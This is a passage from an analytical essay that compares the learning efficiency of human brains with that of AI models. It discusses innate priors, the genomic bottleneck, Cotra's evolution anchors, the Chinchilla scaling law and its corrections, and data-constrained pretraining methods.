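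These results also don't measure what evolution supplied, because people learn some of the priors after birth, such as that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues point out that the priors that mattered most in the game also appear earliest in life. Infants treat objects as connected wholes by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. This is consistent with an innate basis for the most general priors, though a two-month-old has also had two months of practice at seeing. The computation children use to learn priors doesn't need to be counted separately, since it is already included in the brain's 6e23 FLOP by age 18.

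Strong priors can also mislead. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random earned almost four times as much.

### Building human assumptions into a program

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) ran roughly the reverse experiment in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. They wrote a game-playing program, EMPA, with four built-in assumptions: the world consists of kinds of objects, all objects of a kind behave alike, some objects pursue goals, and events happen when objects touch. EMPA searches for the set of rules that best explains its observations so far. It seeks contact with unfamiliar objects to learn more rules, and plans by simulating the game under the best rules it has found.

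EMPA and 300 people played 90 simple games in which every object was a plain coloured block. On 79 of them, EMPA's learning efficiency, which combines levels won with steps taken, was within a factor of ten of people's. A standard deep reinforcement learning program without these assumptions was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

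EMPA's assumptions fit these games unusually well. The experimenters wrote the games in a small description language, and EMPA searches through descriptions in a subset of the same language. A game with ten kinds of objects has over 3.6e37 possible descriptions. Identifying the right one takes only about 125 bits of information, which 125 well-chosen yes-or-no observations could in principle provide. EMPA also receives a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize them. Even with this built-in knowledge, it still needed good methods of exploring and planning. When the experimenters replaced its method of exploring with random moves, or removed parts of its planner, it failed to win even one level of many games.

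People who debated the data gap online with Byrnes disagreed about what EMPA implies. One objected that EMPA isn't a neural network, so it can't explain why neural networks need so much data. Another replied that there is probably nothing special about the human learning algorithm, because an ordinary inference method matched people once it had good priors, and people lost much of their advantage when they couldn't use theirs. That reply is reasonable for small games but much less convincing for childhood learning, because nobody can list in advance the hypotheses a child might need. Tsividis and colleagues also leave open whether the approach would work in environments that fit its assumptions less closely.

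### Children, chicks and networks on the same task

Comparisons on matched tasks suggest that children's priors differ from those of networks and are not always better. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught made-up categories of objects to 24 children aged 5 to 7 and to a convolutional network. Each learner saw six pairs of pictures, with labels on one, three or all six pairs. When shape defined the category and the pictures were easy to compare, children who had seen one labelled pair scored 100%, while the network scored 53%, little better than guessing. When size defined the category, the network scored 91% and the children 69%. When the objects also differed in other ways and all six pairs were labelled, the network scored 100% on size and the children 48%.

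The children's preference for shape is useful for learning the names of things, which usually depend on shape. But by five, a child has had years to discover this, so the study can't show whether the preference is innate.

Newborn animals provide a cleaner test because experimenters can control everything the animals see. In 2023 Pandey, Wood and Wood raised chicks in chambers that contained a single object, and trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on simulations of what a chick would see there. The networks learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks did. The chicks' innate visual priors gave them no clear advantage in how much data they needed for this task. The task covers only a small part of what an animal has to learn, but it is one where an innate advantage seemed likely.

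### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs and 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). Each base pair is one of four letters, or 2 bits, and Cotra puts the total at 750 megabytes. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives 3 gigabytes because it counts a full byte for each letter. Only 1% to 2% of the genome codes for proteins, and only part of the genome is related to the brain.

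A newborn can't inherit anything like a trained network's weights, because the genome is too small to hold them. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of the targets of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would fill around 460 terabytes, 600,000 times the size of the genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch at six orders of magnitude or more. A large language model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, about 2,700 times the size of the genome.

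The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The genome has to contain rules for growing a brain, because it has no room for a wiring diagram. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a generative model, an AI model that can produce many images from a compressed description. Reusing parts also saves space. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes how evolution duplicates a working module and puts the copy to a new use.

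In 2024, Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues published a method that puts artificial networks through a similar bottleneck. Every neuron in a large network has a short label, much as real neurons have surface molecules that guide nerve fibres to them. A small "genomic" network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. A genomic network with 3,000 parameters can generate all million weights of a layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others. Training adjusts only the genomic network's parameters to improve the large network's performance.

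Some of the large networks performed almost as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own, although the method had compressed them by several orders of magnitude. On harder problems, they also adapted better to new tasks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* attributes this to the compression, which keeps general features of a task and discards accidents of training. So a newborn could inherit real skills in very few bytes. But the experiments used small networks and narrow tasks, and knowledge of the world may be much harder to compress than the ability to recognise a digit.

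A small genome can still take an enormous amount of computation to find. In the berry example, a better prior was worth ten bits of evidence. By the same accounting, the 6 billion bits in a genome can save an ideal learner at most about 6 billion bits of evidence. At 4 bits per token, this is 1.5 billion tokens, a tiny part of the trillions that language models train on. The ideal learner here is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible program and favours short ones. It needs surprisingly little data but infinite computation. Real learners can't search like this, and evolution did some of the searching for them by trying out genomes for hundreds of millions of years. A machine could therefore acquire the same 6 billion bits with little computation if engineers or training data supply them, but it would need an enormous amount if it had to repeat the search.

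### Innate training data and innate goals

Genes can also cause the brain to train itself. Before a young mammal first opens its eyes, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retinas and travel to the visual areas of the brain. In computer models, these retinal waves are enough to produce edge detectors and some of the wiring between distant areas. The waves start out coarse and become more detailed, which might suit an immature circuit better than real scenes.

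The waves probably don't save much learning. Real scenes might train the same circuits just as well a few days later, though nobody has tested this by replacing the waves with natural images. Newborns still have to learn language and nearly all their concepts from real experience. Gestation also lasts only roughly 21 million seconds, about 4% of the time from birth to 18. Even if the fetal brain computed at the adult rate throughout, including that time would raise the brain's total computation by only 0.02 orders of magnitude.

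Reward functions are a more promising candidate. In an interview with Patel in December 2025, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued that AI researchers have paid too little attention to them and to loss functions in general. A language model has one simple loss function, its error in predicting the next token. Marblestone thinks evolution may have built many loss functions for different areas of the brain. These would switch on at different stages of development, giving each area its own curriculum. Patel likewise thinks evolution found good loss functions and settings for the learning process, and that people learn the equivalent of a model's parameters during their lives.

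This idea fits the genomic bottleneck well, because a short rule can have a large effect on what a learner experiences. An infant that likes looking at faces will see thousands of examples without a teacher. Some of the best evidence comes from video games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that a program moving at random almost never finds one. Agent57, a DeepMind program that added its own rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations to those from the game, was the first to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in an Atari collection. It still needed far more play than a person does, so curiosity can't be the whole explanation.

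The defender of current methods who debated driving with Byrnes accepts that innate rewards matter but argues that a developer would have to find them. Every animal's life was one trial in evolution's search for good rewards, and a developer needs a substitute for that search. Curiosity is simple enough to rediscover, while rewards that depend on many details of human life might take a lot of computation to find. But a machine doesn't need every innate reward. Byrnes points out in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that it has no heart rate to regulate and no use for an instinctive reaction to big hairy spiders.

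### Skills too recent for evolution

People also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made this argument to Patel in November 2025. He suggested that evolution could explain why people see and move so well, but that if they are also much better than machines at learning to code, people "might just have better machine learning, period".

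This is a good argument against the idea that people learn fast because they have a specialised prior for each subject. It is weaker against broad priors, such as the expectation that things have causes and that complicated things are made of simpler parts, because these help with programming as much as with hunting. People also designed mathematics and programming languages to suit human minds, and students spend years at school before starting calculus. An 18-year-old who starts to program has already done 6e23 FLOP of learning. Quick learning at that age could come from a better algorithm, broad innate priors or what the student has learned since birth.

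Patel's objection is harder to answer because it compares a pretrained model with an educated adult. If the trillions of tokens in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, make up for what evolution gave people, the model should learn its next skill about as easily as the adult does. An educated adult doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. But according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, AI companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples and marking schemes, and the model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at every practice task.

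It is possible to put rough numbers on this. Suppose a developer teaches a language to a model with a trillion parameters by setting 1,000 tasks, with 1,000 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt. That makes 1e10 tokens. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it another 6, so the training uses

8 × 1e12 × 1e10 = 8e22 FLOP.

A person who spends 100 hours on the language uses 3.6e20 FLOP at 1e15 FLOP/s, about 1/220 as much as the machine. The gap for this one skill is +2.3 orders of magnitude, nearly as large as the +2.5 for the illustrative model's whole training. If pretraining had made up for the machine's missing priors, the gap should be much smaller for a new skill. However, the numbers of tasks and tokens are guesses, and halving each of the three factors would cut the gap to +1.4.

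What companies spend may also overstate what models need. A company wants its model to be reliable for millions of customers, a higher standard than a person reaches in 100 hours, and it keeps buying data as long as the improvement pays for itself. Models can also learn some things very quickly. The defender of current methods points out that a model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading the documentation once. But this kind of learning doesn't change the model's parameters, so it is lost once the documentation is no longer in the model's context. Patel's evidence is strongest for skills that take a lot of practice and have to last.

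### How machines acquire priors

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and three other researchers (2025) attribute the data gap in language to priors. They argue that any set of examples fits many possible rules, and a learner's inductive biases determine which it picks. Told that "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asked for another valid string, one learner might answer "3,4 -> 5" because it thinks of counting, while another might answer "3,4 -> 3" because it prefers strings that share characters with the example.

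A network can acquire such biases through training. In meta-learning, researchers train a network on many small learning problems from one family until its weights favour the kinds of solution common in that family. It can then solve a new problem from the family with only a few examples. Griffiths and colleagues describe networks that learned formal languages this way, and they regard a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt as another result of meta-learning. They conclude that a pretrained network can have completely different biases from one that starts from random weights.

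Human text is an especially convenient source of priors because the people who wrote it had human senses, human interests and a human sense of which explanations are plausible. A model that learns to predict the text has to pick up much of this, and it can do so without repeating the evolution that produced it. The model learns these priors from its training tokens, so its training FLOP already includes the compute needed to learn them. A gap measured from a real training run, such as the +2.5, therefore needs no further adjustment for evolution.

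Training data needn't come from people. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) briefly trained language models on moving patterns before showing them any text. Each pattern is a grid of 12 by 12 cells in ten colours. At every step, a small network with random weights sets each cell's next colour based on the current colours of that cell and its eight neighbours. Each sequence uses a different random network, so memorising old patterns doesn't help. To predict what comes next, the language model has to infer the rule from the earlier part of the sequence.

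Models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters trained first on 164 million tokens of these patterns, then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. Models that started with text needed up to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same performance, even when the pattern tokens were counted. The patterns also worked better than a similar warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. This makes sense if the models had learned a general method for finding rules in earlier tokens.

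A factor of 1.6 is 0.2 orders of magnitude. For the largest model, the patterns made up less than 0.2% of all training tokens, so this prior took very little training to instil. The gains on reasoning tests were smaller, and a score on school mathematics problems rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. The speed-up increased between 1.6 and 3 billion parameters, but it is not yet known how well the method works for models hundreds of times larger. The result suggests that some useful priors are general and easy to instil, but it closes only a small part of a gap of two or more orders of magnitude.

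### Three ways to charge for evolution

One option is to count none of evolution's computation as part of the brain's training. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the genome to the code that engineers write for training a model, learning within one life to the training run, and an adult's mind to the trained model. Evolution has no counterpart in the training run because engineers do its job. He argues that people have invented every successful learning algorithm, just as they designed aircraft without using evolution. Automated search is good at finding programs that are complicated but take little computation to run, such as image classifiers. It is less suited to learning algorithms, which rest on a few simple principles but take a lot of computation to test.

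This argument is strong for architectures and learning rules, which take up little space and which engineers have been inventing for decades. It is weaker for detailed knowledge, such as how faces look or how people behave, which nobody knows how to write as code. The argument also assumes that engineers will find whatever evolution found. Until they do, a machine needs extra compute for every skill it learns to make up for the missing part, as Patel describes.

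The second option is to have the machine pay once, at the start of training, which is the catch-up cost that Cotra mentions. If the machine then learns as efficiently as a brain,

efficiency multiplier = (catch-up FLOP + one childhood's FLOP) ÷ one childhood's FLOP.

If a machine needs two childhoods of experience to catch up with a newborn, the multiplier is 3, or +0.5 orders of magnitude. For evolution's head start to explain all of Cotra's +3, a machine would need 999 childhoods, or about 18,000 years of experience, to reach the level of a newborn. That is hard to believe, given how little newborns can do and how quickly infants learn the rest.

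The most expensive option is to pay for evolution in full. Cotra's evolution anchor multiplies the time since the first neurons, about 1e16 seconds, by the computation of all the animals alive at a typical moment. She assumes 1e21 animals that perform 1e4 FLOP/s each, like tiny worms:

1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP.

This is better as an upper limit than as an estimate. AlphaStar took less computation to train than all those animals perform in a second, yet it was much more capable than the first animals with neurons. Evolution also wasted a lot of computation. The number of worms depends on how much food there is, not on how many are needed to search for intelligence, and luck often decides which animals survive. Cotra thought it about 90% likely that 1e41 FLOP or less would be enough with the methods of 2020.

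Her genome anchor falls between these extremes. It assumes that developers have to search for a good learner, as evolution did, but that the search involves only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, 7.5e8. The model runs at 1e16 FLOP/s, and testing it once takes about 5 years of its experience, or 1.6e8 seconds, because some abilities only show their value over a large part of a life. With one test per parameter, the total is

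1e16 × 1.6e8 × 7.5e8 ≈ 1e33 FLOP.

Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10%. She doubted that researchers could soon design such a model, since it would perform over 10 million operations per parameter each second, compared with 1 to 100 in a typical network. She also noted that a mouse's genome is as large as a human's. By the same method, a mouse-sized model that could learn new games within minutes should have cost only about $2 million to train, but by 2020 nobody had produced one.

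The table compares the options for a brain that performs 6e23 FLOP by age 18. The first three rows are also based on a machine that otherwise learns as efficiently as the brain.

| What the machine pays for | Training FLOP | Adjustment (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6e23 | 0 |
| Catching up, at a cost of 2 childhoods | 2e24 | +0.5 |
| Catching up, at a cost of 99 childhoods | 6e25 | +2 |
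| A search over the genome's bytes | 1e33 | +9 |
| All of evolution | 1e41 | +17 |

For a machine that learns from human text and uses algorithms that people designed, a reasonable central value is +0.5, with a range from 0 to +2. The low end applies if innate priors are mostly general and as easy to install as those of Lee and colleagues. The high end allows for priors that engineers can't write down and that text conveys poorly, such as a feel for how objects move and how other people will react. The two search-based anchors belong in a forecast only if the forecaster expects developers to evolve learning algorithms instead of designing them.

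## Allowing for the brain's many synapses and little data

Larger networks usually need less data to reach the same performance, so the brain's size could explain some of its sample efficiency without innate knowledge or a better learning rule. A brain has about 1e14 synapses and about 1e9 seconds to train them. If a person encounters 200 million words by age 18, that is 500,000 synapses for every word. The illustrative language model, by contrast, has 1 trillion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, or 30 tokens for every parameter.

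A larger network also does more computation on each piece of data, so the brain's size could explain part of why it needs less data and still make it less compute-efficient.

### Hinton's packing argument

*The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports Hinton's estimate that the technology behind ChatGPT had 500 billion to 1 trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in the brain. Hinton said GPT-4 still knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He argued that if a network can fit that much more knowledge into about 1% of the connections, it may have a "much better learning algorithm" than people do.

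The argument doesn't account for how much text the network trained on. Suppose a model has 1 trillion connections, holds 300 times as much knowledge as a person and has trained on 6 trillion tokens. It holds 30,000 times as much knowledge per connection as the brain, but it has also trained on 30,000 times as many words as the person, so it learned only a hundredth as much from each word. The model has to pack its knowledge tightly because it has several tokens per parameter, whereas the brain has 500,000 synapses per word and doesn't need to. We would expect this difference whichever learning algorithm is better.

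The efficiency multiplier compares knowledge learned per FLOP. By the rule of 6, training this model takes 3.6e25 FLOP, or 60 times the 6e23 that a brain performs by age 18. If the model learned 300 times as much as the brain, it learned five times as much per FLOP. This mildly supports Hinton's side, but nobody has measured the factor of 300, and it covers only the kind of knowledge that people write down.

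### The Chinchilla law

The standard formula for trading size against data comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, all of them new to the model. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

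People call this the Chinchilla law, after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model, had four times as many parameters and was trained on about a quarter of the data. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher and did better on a wide range of tasks.

The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots on a published graph and refitted the equation. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text made the fit even worse. The corrected constants give an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla, rather than the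 roughly 70 implied by the original constants.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

### How much data a larger network can save

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so on a fixed budget 1% more parameters means about 1% less data. The extra parameters shrink the parameter term by about α percent, and the lost data raises the data term by about β percent. At the best split, called compute-optimal, the gain and the loss cancel:

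α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The parameter term is therefore β/α times as large as the data term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term. Now give the network infinitely many parameters. The parameter term vanishes, and the data term can grow to (1 + β/α) times its old size before the loss is any worse than it was. Because the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of data can fall by a factor of

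(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the original constants this is 1.84^3.51, or about 8.5. The corrected constants give 7.1, as does a separate fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which set both exponents to 0.353. Under this law, making a model larger can reduce the data it needs by at most about nine tenths.

Even a smaller cut in data requires much more computation. With the original constants, and in units of the old data term, the parameter term starts at 0.84 and the total at 1.84. Cutting the data to a fifth multiplies the data term by 5^0.2849, or 1.58, so the parameter term has to shrink to 0.26, or 31% of its old size, to keep the total the same. That takes 0.31^(−1/0.3392), or about 32 times as many parameters. Training this larger network on a fifth of the tokens takes about 6.5 times as much computation.

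| Cut in data | Parameters (original constants) | Computation | Parameters (corrected constants) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.4 times | 1.2 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 times | 32 times | 6.5 times | 62 times | 12 times |
| 7 times | 550 times | 78 times | 240,000 times | 35,000 times |

The two sets of constants give nearly the same results for small savings in data, but different results for savings near the limit. With either set, any saving requires more computation, because the starting split is already compute-optimal.

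### Two readings of the limit

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this limit, which he rounds to a factor of 10, to argue against the idea that models only need more parameters. He puts today's leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, so one or two more orders of magnitude would bring them to the brain's 100 trillion synapses. But people need thousands to millions of times less data than the models do, and a factor of 10 is too small to close that gap. He concludes that humans are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

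With the corrected constants, for 200 million words to leave as small a data term as 30 trillion tokens do, β would have to be 0.59 instead of 0.37, or B would have to be about 78 times smaller. A smaller B would save the same proportion of data at every scale, while a larger β would save a growing proportion as the learner gets more experience. Good priors could lower B if they help equally with everything, or raise β if they make each new thing easier to learn.

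The defender of current methods who debated driving with Byrnes treats size as one of several causes of the data gap, along with priors, replay and planning with a world model. On this view, an animal's lifespan limits how much data it can collect, while evolution can add synapses as long as the body can feed them. The brain is therefore an enormous network trained on very little data, which is an inefficient use of computation but makes sense when experience is limited. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI forecasting, similarly argues that a network the size of the brain would ideally train for millions of years, far longer than a lifetime.

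Byrnes thinks Shulman's argument has some truth but doubts that it explains most of the gap. People plateau in many skills, which would be odd if their brains had received only a tiny fraction of the training they could use. He also sees little reason to expect a law for language models to apply to the cortex, which learns differently.

The two readings are compatible. The defender compares the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses with the rumoured 10 trillion parameters of one of the largest models, a ratio of 15. Under the Chinchilla law, the brain would then need about 4 times less data. Compared with the illustrative model, which has 1 trillion parameters, a brain with 100 trillion synapses would need 5 to 6 times less. In both cases, size explains less than one of the five orders of magnitude in the data gap, so the other causes must explain the rest.

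### Whether the law holds at the brain's proportions

The brain is far outside the range of the experiments behind the law. It has 6,000 times as many connections as the largest model that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, and a person meets a twenty-fifth as many words as their smallest training set contained, or about 0.000002 words per synapse. Besiroglu and colleagues had to leave out five runs in which large models had very little data, in the most extreme case fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of these models had losses up to 70% higher than others trained with similar compute, and nobody knows why. The little evidence there is on networks with so many connections for their data therefore suggests that they do worse than the law predicts. That would make the brain's performance harder to explain by its size.

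If we apply the corrected law to a brain anyway, with 1e14 parameters and 200 million words, it predicts a loss of 3.74. A network with 54 million parameters would reach the same loss by training on 1.4 billion tokens, using less than 5e17 FLOP. An adult understands far more than such a network, so at first sight people do much better than the law predicts.

But the law predicts only how well a model guesses the next token, a task at which language models overtook people years ago. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), a speculative essay, suggests that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was better than people at it, though it does far worse than they do on most other tests. People may therefore be close to the law's curve for next-token loss. They stand out in what they can do after reading so little, which the law doesn't predict. This weakens Patel's argument, but it doesn't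 support using the law to explain human learning by the brain's size either.

Researchers have also tested the law's shape, with mixed results for language models themselves. Its two terms simply add up, so having 400 million tokens instead of 100 million should lower the loss by the same amount in a small network and a large one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that this isn't so when models train repeatedly on a small amount of text. The benefit of extra data grew with the size of the network, presumably because a small network can't make full use of even the smaller set. They proposed a law that ties the two terms together:

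loss = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Here U is the number of different tokens, and ρ sets how sharply the limit on learning switches from size to data. When this law was fitted to runs with up to 300 million tokens, its error in predicting runs with 400 million was about a fifth of the Chinchilla law's.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also shows that the Chinchilla law describes its original runs well, but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla law with another law that links model size and data. The two laws did about equally well far outside a grid of runs when fitted to the full grid, but when they were fitted to only an L-shaped part of it, the Chinchilla law's error was six times as large as the other law's.

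These corrections change the size of the limit but don't remove it. In Xu and colleagues' law, too, a network with infinitely many parameters has a minimum loss that depends on how much data it is trained on. The factor of 7 to 8.5 is best taken as a rough guide to how much a larger network can help under ordinary training, and other ways of training could change it.

### Fixing the data and adding computation

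Experiments can test this directly by holding the data fixed and increasing computation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used 200 million tokens of web text, about as many words as a person meets by adulthood. They began with the usual approach of making the network larger and going through the text several times. This soon stopped working because the networks memorised the text and got worse at predicting new text. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss from this approach was 3.75.

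The remedy was much stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training, at up to 30 times the usual strength. Larger networks then did better every time, and extrapolating the trend gave a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large network. The part of the loss that depends on parameter count shrank with an exponent of 1.02, against 0.34 in the Chinchilla law, so a well-regularised network gets most of the benefit of size at a much smaller size.

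An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting parameters, did even better. One explanation is that a single network tends to learn only one of several useful clues in the data, while separately trained networks learn different ones. The estimated loss fell to 3.17 as the ensemble included ever more and ever larger networks.

Kim and colleagues calculated how much more text the usual approach would need to match these losses. It would need 2.29 times as much to match regularisation alone and 5.17 times as much to match regularisation with ensembles. Both figures are for infinitely large systems. The best real ensemble, five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual approach would with 3.75 times the data.

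In the same work, ensembles of eight models trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematics scored slightly higher than one model trained on 73 billion, which the paper counts as 17.5 times less data. This larger figure calls for more caution because about half of the improvement over the ordinary 4-billion-token run came from smaller batches and repeated passes, which the 73-billion-token run did not use.

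Later work has added to these savings:

- *q0* (2026) reports a saving of about 12.9 times on 100 million tokens, using networks with 1.8 billion parameters. It builds its ensemble from snapshots of a network at different points in training, has later snapshots learn from earlier ones, and fits the weight each member gets in the average.
- Xu and colleagues hid random tokens in the input as an extra exercise during training. On top of strong weight decay, this was worth about 1.3 times as much data.
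- In 2025 Yang and colleagues introduced synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. It finds pairs of related documents in the training text, trains a model to write one from the other, and uses that model to write new documents for training. With networks of 3 and 6 billion parameters, it recovered up to 60% of the improvement on question answering that 20 times as much real text would have brought. (The method also relies on an outside model to find the pairs.)

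The saving in *q0* is already larger than the Chinchilla limit, and it starts from a different baseline, so the limit isn't a barrier for machines. But that saving would only narrow the data gap from a factor of 150,000 to one of more than 10,000. These methods also don't seem to put networks on a steeper curve. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found nearly the same data exponent, 0.23 to 0.24, with and without the improvements. That implies the methods reduce the data needed by the same factor at every scale, as a smaller B would.

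All of these experiments are small. The ensemble of five took about 1.3e20 FLOP to train, by the rule of 6 and assuming 16 passes through the text. A brain at 1e15 FLOP/s performs that much computation in a day and a half. Nobody has yet used a childhood's worth of computation to train a network on a childhood's worth of words. One practical obstacle is training time. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that getting the most from fixed data can take so many sequential updates that training would run past any reasonable deadline, however many chips were available.

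In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) add an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla law and conclude that beyond a certain point extra computation should go into a larger network rather than more repetition of the data. This supports the defender's view that a learner with little data should be large. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that regularisation and ensembles keep reducing the data needed well after ordinary training has started to overfit. In nearly every case, though, this takes more computation.

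### Whether a synapse equals a parameter

So far each synapse has counted as one parameter. Byrnes thinks this overstates the brain's capacity by two or three orders of magnitude. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores information that a 2022 language model also stored, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip, and that this would compress to about 1e10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold at most about 1e11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes, which is 0.001 bits per synapse for 1e14 synapses. As a check, storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also come to about 10 gigabytes, and Byrnes thinks even that rate is rather high.

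He gives several explanations for why so many synapses store so little information, including the duplicated feature detectors in visual areas. Synapses also have to do calculations, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations might need 1,000 synapses. And clusters of 10 synapses may form one working connection. If those clusters are repeated in 10 neighbouring columns of cortex, that redundancy alone accounts for a factor of 100 in the number of synapses.

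One reader objected that the estimate of 1e10 bits is circular because it relies on a 2022 model already holding everything that human-level language requires. This criticism is fair. The same reader argued that spare capacity may help a brain learn even if it stores nothing there, and Kim and colleagues' results offer some support. They used an ensemble of eight networks, with 2.4 billion parameters in total, to generate text, and trained a new network of 300 million parameters on both that text and the real data. The small network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement, so most of the extra parameters had helped with learning but weren't needed to hold the result. A brain could likewise need far more synapses to learn its 10 gigabytes than to store them.

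Cannell replies that fast circuits are never compact. His example is a three-dimensional scene stored in a small neural network. The network takes up little memory, but a computer has to use every parameter to work out the colour of a single point. A large branching index of the scene takes up much more memory but finds the same point in a few steps. Cannell thinks the brain similarly uses extra synapses to save operations, by running a larger and sparser version of the circuit found in a language model. Byrnes doubts this because, by his estimate, the brain does no more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3 did.

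Whether much of the brain's size goes into speed, as Cannell argues, or into duplication, as Byrnes argues, its 1e14 synapses correspond to fewer than 1e14 parameters of a dense network. With Byrnes's factor of 1,000, the brain would have the equivalent of 1e11 parameters, fewer than the illustrative model, so size could explain none of the data gap.

Evidence from dendrites, however, suggests that a neuron's branches do a lot of processing that a simple count of synapses misses. In 2021 Beniaguev and colleagues built a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex and trained artificial networks to imitate it. A good imitation took a network 5 to 8 layers deep. But nobody tested how many real neurons it would take to imitate an artificial network, and that might also take many. Much of the simulated detail may also be useless to the brain. Similarly, engineers describe a transistor with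 a 22-parameter physical model, although all it does in a computer is switch on and off.

Counting each synapse as 1,000 parameters would hardly change the conclusion about data. Under the corrected law, a brain-sized network with 100 times the illustrative model's parameters already reduces the data needed by a factor of 5.3, and an infinitely large one would reduce it by a factor of only 7.1. If each synapse counts for too few parameters, however, the brain's size could explain none of the saving.

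*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that brains are vastly oversized networks that learn in very large steps from a small, varied set of experiences. It notes that people can lose half of their brain early in life and still develop surprisingly well, which suggests that much of the brain's capacity is surplus. Such a network would perform poorly for a long time and memorise little, but would end up with solutions that apply much more widely. If brains do learn this way, ordinary scaling laws would hardly apply to them, because those laws describe a different way of training. The essay rates the idea as unlikely, and testing it would require training networks with several trillion parameters at unusually high learning rates.

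### The effect on the multiplier

Size affects the multiplier mainly because a developer can choose how large a network to train and how much data to give it, while a brain is limited to one lifetime of experience. A machine with the brain's learning algorithm could always match the brain's size and amount of data, so this choice can't increase the computation it needs and will usually reduce it.

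The corrected Chinchilla law gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose a person's experience, including sensory input, amounts to 100 billion tokens, which is within Patel's range. The table compares a dense network with the brain's proportions to a compute-optimal network that reaches the same loss.

| Parameters equivalent to a brain | FLOP with the brain's proportions | FLOP when compute-optimal | Adjustment (orders of magnitude) |
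|---|---|---|---|
| 1e11 | 6e22 | 3e22 | −0.3 |
| 1e12 | 6e23 | 7e22 | −0.9 |
| 1e14 | 6e25 | 1.3e23 | −2.7 |

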